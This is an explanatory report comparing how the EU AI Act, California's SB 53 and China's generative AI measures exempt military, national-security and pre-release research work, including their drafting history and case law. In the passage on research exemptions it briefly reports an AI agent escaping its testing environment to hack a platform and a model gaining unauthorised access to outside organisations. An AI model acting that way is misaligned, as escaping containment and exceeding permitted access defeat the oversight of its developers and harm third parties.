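# Military, national-security and research exemptions in frontier AI rules

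## What frontier AI rules require and how an exemption works

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. By December 2026 the European Union, California and China all have binding rules covering the companies that build these models, but each leaves some work outside its rules. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, along with some research. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) does not apply where it conflicts with a US federal government contract. China's measures on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public. An exemption is any clause that leaves a developer, project, use or risk outside a rule, though the AI Act uses the word "exclusion".

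An exemption is worth as much as the duties it lifts, and those differ a good deal from place to place.

### The EU's duties

The AI Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a working product or tool, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component inside it, such as the language model that generates the chatbot's answers. The opening of Article 2, as amended in July 2026, names both (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

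The duties for an AI system depend on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts uses into four levels of risk, with social scoring among the banned practices and CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. A package of amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties for a model depend mainly on its capability and fall on its provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that builds its own model into its own product has both sets of duties. Because the two sets are separate, a clause that excludes a military *system* leaves open whether the duties still apply to the model inside it, which may also run a civilian product.

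The Act calls a model that can do many tasks and go into many products a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing used in training) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The test has exceptions. For example, a model trained with ten times that much computing, but only to transcribe speech, is too narrow to count.

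Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The Act imposes heavier duties on providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls in this category unless its provider can show otherwise. The July 2026 amendments did not change this threshold, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page confirms. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that its model will cross the threshold, and since companies plan their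 computing in advance, that deadline can fall before training ends. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than one would expect from its training compute, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what these providers must do beyond the ordinary GPAI duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)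 lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI among the harms of concern. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of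 models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California's duties

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), signed in September 2025, is mostly a disclosure law and sets no minimum level of safety for models. Its threshold is more than 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU figure, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

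All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Smaller developers' reports need only basic details, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

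Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, secure unreleased models and manage risk from internal use, meaning the company's own use of a model, whether or not it is ever sold. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

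Nearly all of these requirements depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The framework, the assessments and the three-monthly summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so if the legislature removes a kind of danger from the definition, none of these documents will cover it.

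### China's duties

China's rules have no computing threshold. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August of that year, apply to a developer when it offers a service to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. The model's size does not matter, so even a huge model falls outside the rules if it is used only in the laboratory.

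Providers must use lawfully sourced training data, label generated images and video, remove illegal content and handle complaints. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Older statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law set the penalties. If they set no penalty for a violation, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious.

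The Measures focus on content, data and public order, and have no equivalent of California's catastrophic risk or the EU's systemic risk. A Chinese developer that keeps its model in-house therefore avoids different obligations from those that a European or Californian exemption removes. Even if it released the model, the Measures would not require it to assess catastrophic risk.

### Four ways to write an exemption

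A legislature can exempt work by its purpose, by its stage, by its audience, or by giving way to another authority.

The AI Act's military exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its technical features, so the same software can be exempt when an army uses it but covered when a hospital does. A system can also have several purposes, and these can change. An army tool for analysing drone footage may later be used by the border police, which makes it a dual-use system, meaning one supplied for both a military and a civilian or police purpose.

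An exemption by stage covers work up to some event, usually release. The AI Act's definition of a GPAI model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and Article 2(8) also puts them outside the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU. The weakness of this approach is that a model can do harm before release. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office has sent both companies questions about the incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers argue that the research exemption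 puts testing out of the Office's reach, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports.

China exempts developers that have not offered a service to the public, regardless of how powerful the model is or why it was built. SB 53 reflects the same idea to a small extent. It requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to a third party, but not when the developer gives the model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation.

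SB 53 has a different kind of exemption for federal contracts. The law does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. This removes only the conflicting duty, so a company with a Pentagon contract is still a frontier developer and must meet the law's other duties. A separate clause exempts a type of risk, rather than a company or project, by leaving risk from lawful federal activity out of the definition of catastrophic risk.

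### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company called Tamarack has $2 billion in yearly revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to cross both the EU's and California's thresholds. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the company sells in all three places and to the armed forces of each.

| What Tamarack does with the model | AI Act | SB 53 | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
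| Trains and tests it, with no release | Disputed | Covered, but no transparency report yet | Exempt |
| Has its engineers use it to run a service for customers | Probably covered | Covered, including the three-monthly risk summaries | Exempt, if the public cannot use the model |
| Sells access to anyone through a programming interface | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Adapts it for the armed forces | System exempt if that is its only use; the model is less clear | Covered, except where a federal contract strictly conflicts | Probably exempt, since an army is not the public |

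The model is the same in every row, but the fact that each law treats as decisive changes, which is why the EU and California differ in the first row. California's duties apply to a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to, so Tamarack owes a safety framework and incident reports even though it has sold nothing. In the EU, the answer depends on which text one starts from. Under the research exclusion, Tamarack seems to owe nothing yet. But in its guidelines, the European Commission dates a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that gives the model its general abilities, and expects risk assessment from then on. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

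The second row is also less certain than it looks. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. The European Commission's earlier Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), exempted purely internal use only for models without systemic risk. Tamarack would have trouble claiming an exemption for internal use under either document. In China, the model itself doesn't raise this problem, but the Measures apply to any generative service that Tamarack offers to the public.

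### Thresholds and redactions

Two other things can look like an exemption from outside. One is a threshold. If Tamarack had used 5 × 10^25 operations, its model would fall under the EU's systemic-risk duties but not SB 53, because it would be below California's threshold. Further training could push it over that threshold. Thresholds also protect those who adapt other people's models. Under the Commission's rough test, a firm that modifies a GPAI model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing. For the model in the table, that is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so a defence contractor could adapt it heavily without coming near the threshold.

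Both numbers may change. The Commission must update the EU's number when changes in the technology make it necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the state's definitions.

The other is redaction. SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must still write the whole document, keep the full version for five years, and describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state but are exempt from California's public records law. The EU has a similar system, in which developers give technical documentation to the AI Office on request, the office must keep it confidential, and the public sees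 little beyond the training summary.

In all these cases a document exists, and an authority either has it or knows whom to ask for it. An exempt developer may have no such document and may not have to disclose that it is exempt. SB 53 requires no notice from a company that relies on a conflict with a federal contract, and the Interim Measures require none from a developer that does not offer its model to the public.

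## 2021–2024: How defence and research were excluded from the EU AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a one-sentence military exclusion under which the AI Act "shall not apply to AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A recital, one of the non-binding opening paragraphs that explain an EU law, limited the exclusion to uses within the "exclusive remit" of the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy. The proposal had no exclusion for national security. For research, it had only a line in another recital stating that the ban on manipulative AI should not stifle legitimate studies.

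The Act that became law in 2024 excludes defence and national security, extends those exclusions to private companies, and leaves out most research on AI systems before their release. Member states had pressed for all of this from the first months of negotiation.

### What governments asked for in 2021

Seventeen governments sent written comments that autumn to the Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) tabulates their replies. Nine wanted a clause to exclude or safeguard national security. Belgium, Estonia, Latvia and Spain each proposed adding national security to the Commission's sentence, and the Netherlands asked for the same in general terms. France wanted a clause preserving Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of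 each member state. A tenth government, Finland, asked only that the Act clarify how it relates to systems developed or used for national security.

The Czech Republic, Denmark and Sweden went further. The Czech government wanted to exclude systems used "predominantly" for national security or defence, because it thought exclusive military use was hard to establish. It gave the example of an air-defence system that might one day be used against an asteroid heading for Earth. It also objected that, under the Commission's draft, a system would not be covered by the Act if an intelligence agency built it, but would be covered if the agency bought it, because the seller would have placed it on the market. Denmark and Sweden wanted the exclusion to apply whether a public body or a private company did the work. Sweden added that very few systems are developed only for national security or defence.

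According to France, the Commission thought a clause excluding national security was unnecessary because national security was outside the Act "by nature". France also reported that several institutions feared the EU's Court of Justice would disagree unless the exclusion was explicit. Sweden shared this concern and cited the rulings that had prompted it.

Malta, by contrast, wanted the Act to cover military systems too, with exemptions only after a public consultation and a human rights impact assessment. Slovakia asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had the power to regulate in this area. Other governments may have taken positions that are still secret, because the Council blacked out parts of the table before releasing it in January 2022.

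Belgium and the Czech Republic wanted the Act to exclude all research. Sweden wanted to exclude only research that follows recognised ethical standards, and Spain only research that was not about to reach the market. Portugal worried about developers who upload models to open-source repositories, and wanted the definition of placing on the market to leave out internal research. Slovakia agreed that the Act should be clear about research, but warned that it is hard to tell when research ends because many AI systems keep changing.

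On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which chaired the Council at the time, circulated a first compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The text extended the military exclusion to national security and dropped its link to the Common Foreign and Security Policy. It also added two research clauses. The first exempted systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and the second exempted research activity, but only "in so far as such activity does not lead to or entail" placing a system on the market or putting it into service.

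The same draft would not have applied any of the Act's requirements to general-purpose AI systems. The governments therefore wrote their military exclusion before the Act contained any duties for general-purpose models, which may help explain why the exclusion mentions only systems.

### The negotiations with Parliament

The Council settled its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Less than three weeks earlier, France's representative had told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes the remark from leaked minutes. At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France.

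The Council's new wording dropped the word "exclusively" and was broader than anything in the 2021 drafts. The version quoted in *The Dawn of Regulated AI* (Hoffmeister, 2024) excluded activities outside the scope of EU law "and in any event activities concerning military, defence or national security".

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, without the national-security exclusion. In September, Spain, which then chaired the Council, asked the other governments whether they could move towards Parliament's position. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) describes the possible concession as a "minor alignment" with the wording of the Data Act, another EU law. Talks on 2 and 3 October produced no agreement. In a follow-up note of 17 October, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament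 and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), Spain moved national security into a package with prohibited practices and police uses of AI, so that negotiators could trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed on general-purpose models and the Council's on security. A Parliament source involved in the talks told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over the exemption was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

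The Council's draft from the final talks, which Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List*, partly reversed the loss by restoring the word "exclusively". It excluded systems used "exclusively for military or defence purposes" and protected governments' powers over national security in a separate sentence. National security was added to the list of exclusive purposes before the Act became law.

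| Text | Purposes excluded | Must the purpose be exclusive? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Yes |
| Slovenian compromise, November 2021 | Military, national security | Yes |
| Council position, December 2022 | Military, defence, national security | No |
| Council draft in the final talks, December 2023 | Military, defence; separate protection for national-security powers | Yes, for military and defence |
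| Final Act, 2024 | Military, defence, national security; separate protection for national-security powers | Yes |

In *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023), Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, gave one explanation for why France cared so much. He said that countries like France do not want to be constrained, and that national courts can apply an exemption in the Act itself, whereas enforcing the treaties requires the Court of Justice. This is only partly right, because the Court of Justice still makes the final decision on what any EU law means, even if national courts apply the exemption first.

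### The final wording

Article 2(3) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has three parts, which one can call the powers clause, the purpose clause and the output clause.

Under the powers clause, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law. It also does not affect governments' national-security powers, "regardless of the type of entity" to which they entrust the work. A ministry that hires a company to run a counter-terrorism database can therefore invoke the clause just as an intelligence agency can.

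The purpose clause excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It applies whether or not the system is modified, and regardless of the type of entity involved. The phrase "in so far as" allows the Act to cover one use of a system and not another. It is harder to say how "exclusively" applies to a general-purpose model, which nearly always has other uses.

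The Act normally covers a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, even if the system itself has not been placed on the market or put into service there. The output clause exempts such systems when the output is used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. An American firm could analyse satellite images on its own servers and send the results to a European defence ministry without coming under the Act.

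Two separate paragraphs of the Act exclude research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if someone "specifically developed" them for scientific research and development and put them into service for that "sole purpose". Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before release or first use. This activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

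Article 2(8) is much wider than the version in the Slovenian presidency's 2021 draft. That draft did not protect company research in so far as it led to a product, so a firm developing a chatbot for sale could hardly have relied on it. The final version depends on timing instead. The same firm can invoke it until the day the chatbot is released, although lawyers disagree about how far it protects the developer of a model with systemic risk. The final Act's two research exemptions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), also mention AI models, while the defence exclusion in Article 2(3) does not.

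### The governments' reasons

The legislators set out their case in *Recital 24*, with separate arguments for national security and defence.

The main argument for excluding national security is that the EU can legislate only where the treaties allow it, and Article 4(2) leaves national security to the member states. On this view, a European law on intelligence agencies' tools would take over a responsibility that governments never gave the EU. The recital adds that security work has its own operational needs and national rules. It does not explain why contractors should benefit too, but the Czech complaint about procurement gives a reason. Agencies buy much of their software, so regulating the seller would in effect regulate the agency.

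The point about national rules has some substance. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, give the example of the 2017 Dutch law governing the intelligence services, which already requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithmic models. These requirements may amount to much the same as the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and accuracy. But the argument depends on each country's law, and they doubt that it works for states whose intelligence services have a questionable record.

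The recital also cites Article 4(2) for defence, along with the EU's common defence policy. That policy has its own chapter in the Treaty on European Union, under which governments normally decide unanimously. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, where a majority of governments can outvote the rest. A military chapter in the Act would have moved defence questions from unanimous decisions to majority voting.

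The last argument is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. This makes some sense for weapons, since product-safety law is meant to stop products from injuring people. The laws of war at least address the right questions, such as whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians. The argument is weaker for an army's payroll or recruitment software, and it doesn't apply to domestic surveillance, whose exclusion the recital justifies on other grounds. Constantino and van der Linden also object that the laws of war are enforced years after the harm, if at all.

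The recital then deals with dual-use systems, much as Estonia had asked in 2021. If the border police use an army's drone-footage tool, even temporarily, their use falls under the Act and they must make sure the tool complies. If a firm sells the tool to both the army and the police from the start, the firm must make it comply. The army's use stays outside the Act in both cases, and would even if the army had bought an ordinary civilian product.

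### The objections from civil society

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), based in The Hague, answered the Slovenian draft with a counter-proposal, *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*. Seven other organisations signed it, including European Digital Rights, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch.

ECNL first complained that the term "military purposes" was vague. The EU treaties refer to military operations, assets and capabilities but never define it. ECNL asked whether the term would cover a peacekeeping force that used facial and emotion recognition on a local population, or a company that developed a military system before any army had ordered it.

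ECNL rejected the argument about the EU's power over national security. It argued that the AI Act sets basic requirements so that systems are accurate, robust and secure, and does not tell governments what their security policy should be. ECNL warned that excluding security agencies would mean unreliable tools where mistakes do the most harm, and would let governments revive banned practices, such as live facial recognition in public spaces, by invoking national security.

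ECNL also thought it impossible to identify in advance a technology made only for national security. It cited Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that was nominally a national-security product but that police forces allegedly also used and abused. This is a good objection to a test based on the developer's intentions, and the final Act partly meets it by covering police use of national-security systems. But somebody has to find out about that use first, and an agency that considers itself exempt has no duty under the Act to report it.

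The counter-proposal would have limited the military exclusion to operations by military forces under the EU's foreign and security policy. Governments could still have claimed national-security exemptions, but these would not have displaced other EU law. The final text includes neither change. After the December 2023 deal, ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* warned that a "blanket" exemption would compromise the Act's other protections.

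Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer and critic of state surveillance, did not expect much to change. He told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice lawful, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel answered that constitutional oversight usually begins after the violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

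### The challenge from the Court's case law

The most serious legal objection is that the exclusion contradicts the case law of the Court of Justice. It starts from *La Quadrature du Net*, an October 2020 ruling on French and Belgian rules that required telecommunications companies to keep data on their customers. The governments argued that the rules served national security and therefore fell outside the EU's authority.

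The Court disagreed. It accepted that governments define their own security interests, but held that a national-security aim does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) interprets the judgment as limiting the exception to what the state does itself, without any private party. Once a government imposes obligations on companies in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies and the Court can review the measure.

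The AI Act makes no such distinction, since Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity". An intelligence agency that writes its own software would be exempt on either approach. A company that supplies or runs the software for the agency is exempt under the Act but, on Vogiatzoglou's reading, not under the case law. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law belongs to the EU's primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. If so, the case law prevails where the two conflict.

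Hoffmeister reaches a similar conclusion from a longer line of cases, going back to 1997, in which the Court refused to treat security measures as automatically outside EU law. The Commission had raised the same problem with the Data Act, whose wording Spain offered as a model in 2023. Hoffmeister's criticism that the exclusion is far too broad applies less strongly to the wording that became law, because it was aimed at the Council's version, which lacked the word "exclusively".

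Sweden had made the governments' case in its 2021 comments, three years before Vogiatzoglou wrote. It drew the opposite lesson from *La Quadrature du Net* and a related British case, arguing that since Article 4(2) alone might not keep security work out of an EU law, legislators should write the exclusion into the law itself. It recommended a clause that the Council had drafted in February 2021 for a planned regulation on electronic privacy. Vogiatzoglou calls the AI Act's version almost identical to that clause.

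The disagreement depends on whether the Court in *La Quadrature du Net* was interpreting Article 4(2) itself or only an existing directive on electronic privacy, which already regulated telecommunications companies. If the ruling was only about the directive's scope, it does not stop legislators from giving a different law a narrower scope. They cannot overrule the Court's interpretation of Article 4(2), but even if the ruling was about that article, a treaty article that does not *require* an exemption does not obviously *forbid* one, and the EU has no general duty to regulate every company it could. Sweden seems to have the better argument on whether the clause is valid.

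The case law may matter more for how widely the clause applies. The Court interprets security exceptions strictly, and in the 2020 ruling it defined national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country or threaten its population, such as terrorism. It treated public security, which the AI Act does cover, as a separate category that includes the general risk of serious crime. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can draw this line when a product goes on sale, since the same threat could fall into either category depending on how grave and immediate it is. A strict court could still use the distinction to stop a government from relabelling ordinary policing or border control as national security.

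Other EU law also limits the benefit of the exclusion. Vogiatzoglou points out that data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when an agency's system relies on personal data that private companies collected. Vogiatzoglou also expects that suppliers serving both police and intelligence agencies will have to build two versions of their systems, one compliant and one not, which may not be profitable. Under Recital 24, though, a supplier can avoid this by selling one compliant version to all its customers.

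No case on the exclusion had reached the Court when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024. A later dispute over facial recognition in Hungary might have produced one. ECNL and two other groups have urged the Commission to act against Hungary for breaching the Act's prohibitions, but Hungary had not invoked national security, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. Until a government invokes national security and someone challenges it, the Commission and national authorities have to decide how strictly to apply the exclusion.

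## 2023–2026: China's exemption for work not offered to the public

China wrote its exemption in three months, while the EU's institutions argued over theirs for more than two years. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and closed the comment period on 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. In July it issued the final Interim Measures with six other government bodies, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Unlike the draft, the final text includes an express exemption for research or in-house work.

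### From the April draft to the July text

The phrase "to the public" was already in the April draft, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives in both languages, so regulators did not add it in July to exempt researchers. Its placement in the draft was ambiguous. Article 2 mentioned the research, development and use of generative AI products, and then the provision of services to the public, and lawyers disagreed about whether these were two separate activities or one.

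DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated the draft rules as covering both research and public services, and the law firm Hogan Lovells read them the same way. The Chinese firm Zhong Lun, in *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*, translated the two as a single condition. In that version, the rules applied to research and development only "when they become services to the general public", so scientific research and internal use seemed to fall outside them. The Chinese grammar seems to favour Zhong Lun's reading, because a single closing particle governs the whole phrase. But another article defined a provider as anyone who used generative AI to offer services such as chat or text generation, without mentioning the public, so a company that ran a chatbot for its own staff could fit the definition.

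The July text removed the doubt. Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a marked-up comparison by another Chinese law firm, shows that the drafters deleted "research and development" from the opening sentence of Article 2. The words now appear in the exemption.

| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Use of the technology to provide services to the public |
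| Express exemption | None | Organisations that develop or use the technology without serving the mainland public |
| Training data | Provider must ensure that it is accurate and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve its accuracy and diversity |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

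*Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, traces the exemption to the public comments. In their account, it responded to model developers who wanted a lighter burden while they were still building, and to ordinary companies that wanted to use generative AI for office work without becoming regulated providers. They also place the final text's support for research in the context of American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

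The change also fitted the leadership's priorities. An official explanation of the Measures, the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, opens with Xi Jinping's instruction to a Politburo meeting to value the development of general-purpose AI, foster innovation and guard against risk. The CAC had published the draft alone, but the bodies that joined it in issuing the July text included the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Both have an interest in the industry's growth and may have pushed for the change, though this is only an inference from the list of signatories. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025), a study by a Kobe University scholar, calls the July text a sharp turn towards innovation, away from a draft that had covered everything from development to service.

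The exemption probably relieved laboratories of fewer duties than Duan and colleagues suggest when they write that it "greatly reduces the compliance burden" of developing a model. Even on the broadest interpretation of the draft, nearly all of its duties fell on providers, and a laboratory with no users would have had few of them. For a company that planned to release its model, the softer rules on training data may have helped more than the exemption. The exemption most clearly benefited businesses that used AI internally, since the draft had left them unsure whether they were providers.

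### Article 2 clause by clause

The exemption is the third paragraph of Article 2. It names industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies and "related professional bodies, etc." The "etc." keeps the list open, but this matters little because the first paragraph already limits the Measures to services for the public. An organisation missing from the list would still be outside them if it offered no such service.

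These organisations may "research, develop, and use" generative AI technology. This exemption is broader than the EU's exclusion for scientific research, which applies only when research is the sole purpose. A Chinese company can build a model for profit, use it to run its factories and remain exempt.

The only condition is that the organisation has not provided generative AI services to the public in mainland China. A company that serves only foreign customers therefore meets it. The exemption lasts until a public service begins in mainland China, even if the developer plans to offer one later.

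Once a company offers a service to the public, the rules also cover some of the work it did beforehand. Article 7 requires providers to pre-train on lawfully sourced data, and Article 8 requires them to write clear rules for the people who label data during development. Inspectors can ask a provider where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. A company can ignore the training rules permanently only if it never releases a model, so one that intends to release a model has good reason to follow them from the start.

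### Staff tools, business customers and published weights

An unreleased model is the easy case. Its developer owes nothing under the Measures, even if the model writes the company's own code.

A tool for a company's own staff is nearly as easy a case, since Duan and colleagues say the change was meant to protect this use, among others. A bank that gives its analysts a chatbot is exempt even if the underlying model is foreign. If the bank put the same model into an app for its customers, it would have to comply, and Duan and colleagues expect that regulators could punish the bank itself. If the analysts publish reports that the chatbot wrote, the bank still seems to be exempt from the Measures, because the public receives text but not a service for generating it.

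Lawyers disagree more about a model sold only to businesses. Zhong Lun thought the draft left open whether companies count as "the public" and asked regulators to clarify. Covington's lawyers noted on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, that the draft did not distinguish between individual and enterprise customers, although some of its duties seemed better suited to consumer services. On that reading, selling only to businesses would not clearly exempt a developer.

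The final text did not settle whether companies that supply models only to other businesses are exempt. Article 22 counts supply through a programming interface as providing a generative AI service, which suggests that they are not. But Article 2 defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public, so Article 22 does not resolve the question. The answer probably depends on what the customer does with the model. A supplier whose only customer is a steelmaker that uses the model to plan maintenance has a good claim to be exempt. The claim is much weaker if the supplier's customers build consumer apps, because the public then uses the model indirectly.

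The second supplier may have to file its algorithms with the authorities even if it is exempt from the Interim Measures. Since January 2023, China has had separate rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated text, sound, images and the like. These rules apply to "technical supporters" as well as to the companies that run the services. Both must file their algorithms if the service can sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to three more Han Kun lawyers, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

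Published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are even harder to classify. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. One can argue that posting them online is a service to the public, since Article 22 covers programming interfaces "and other means" and any mainland resident can download the file. The counterargument is that the person who downloads the model, rather than the publisher, generates the content, and that person may never deal with the publisher again.

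The drafting history supports treating the mere publication of model weights as exempt. The April draft held providers responsible for interfaces and other means that "support others to themselves generate" content, which fits published weights fairly well. The July text dropped those words and refers only to providing services, though a regulator could still read "other means" to include publishing weights. In practice the question often doesn't arise, because a developer that also runs a public chatbot on the same model is already a provider.

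If publishing weights is not a service, the duties fall on whoever turns the weights into a public product in China, and the developer of the original model may have none. The question affects large, widely used models. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reports an NDRC spokesman saying in July that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had both released open models on the scale of a trillion parameters in the first half of 2026, and that Chinese models had passed ten billion downloads worldwide.

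### Ethics review before release

China's ethics rules apply to research whether or not it leads to a product. The first set, which covers all of science, took effect in December 2023. It required organisations doing sensitive AI research to set up ethics committees, according to AGORA's text of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). Ten government departments adopted an AI-specific version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

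China's AI ethics review rules cover research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A company doing such work must have an ethics committee or hire an outside review centre. Before a project starts, the person in charge must submit a plan describing the algorithm, data, testing methods and expected uses, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the rules in full.

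The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It considers, among other things, whether the system would stay reliable in extreme situations, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether someone can trace what went wrong from its logs. It must review the project again at least once a year and can suspend or end it. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life, two members can review the project under a simplified procedure.

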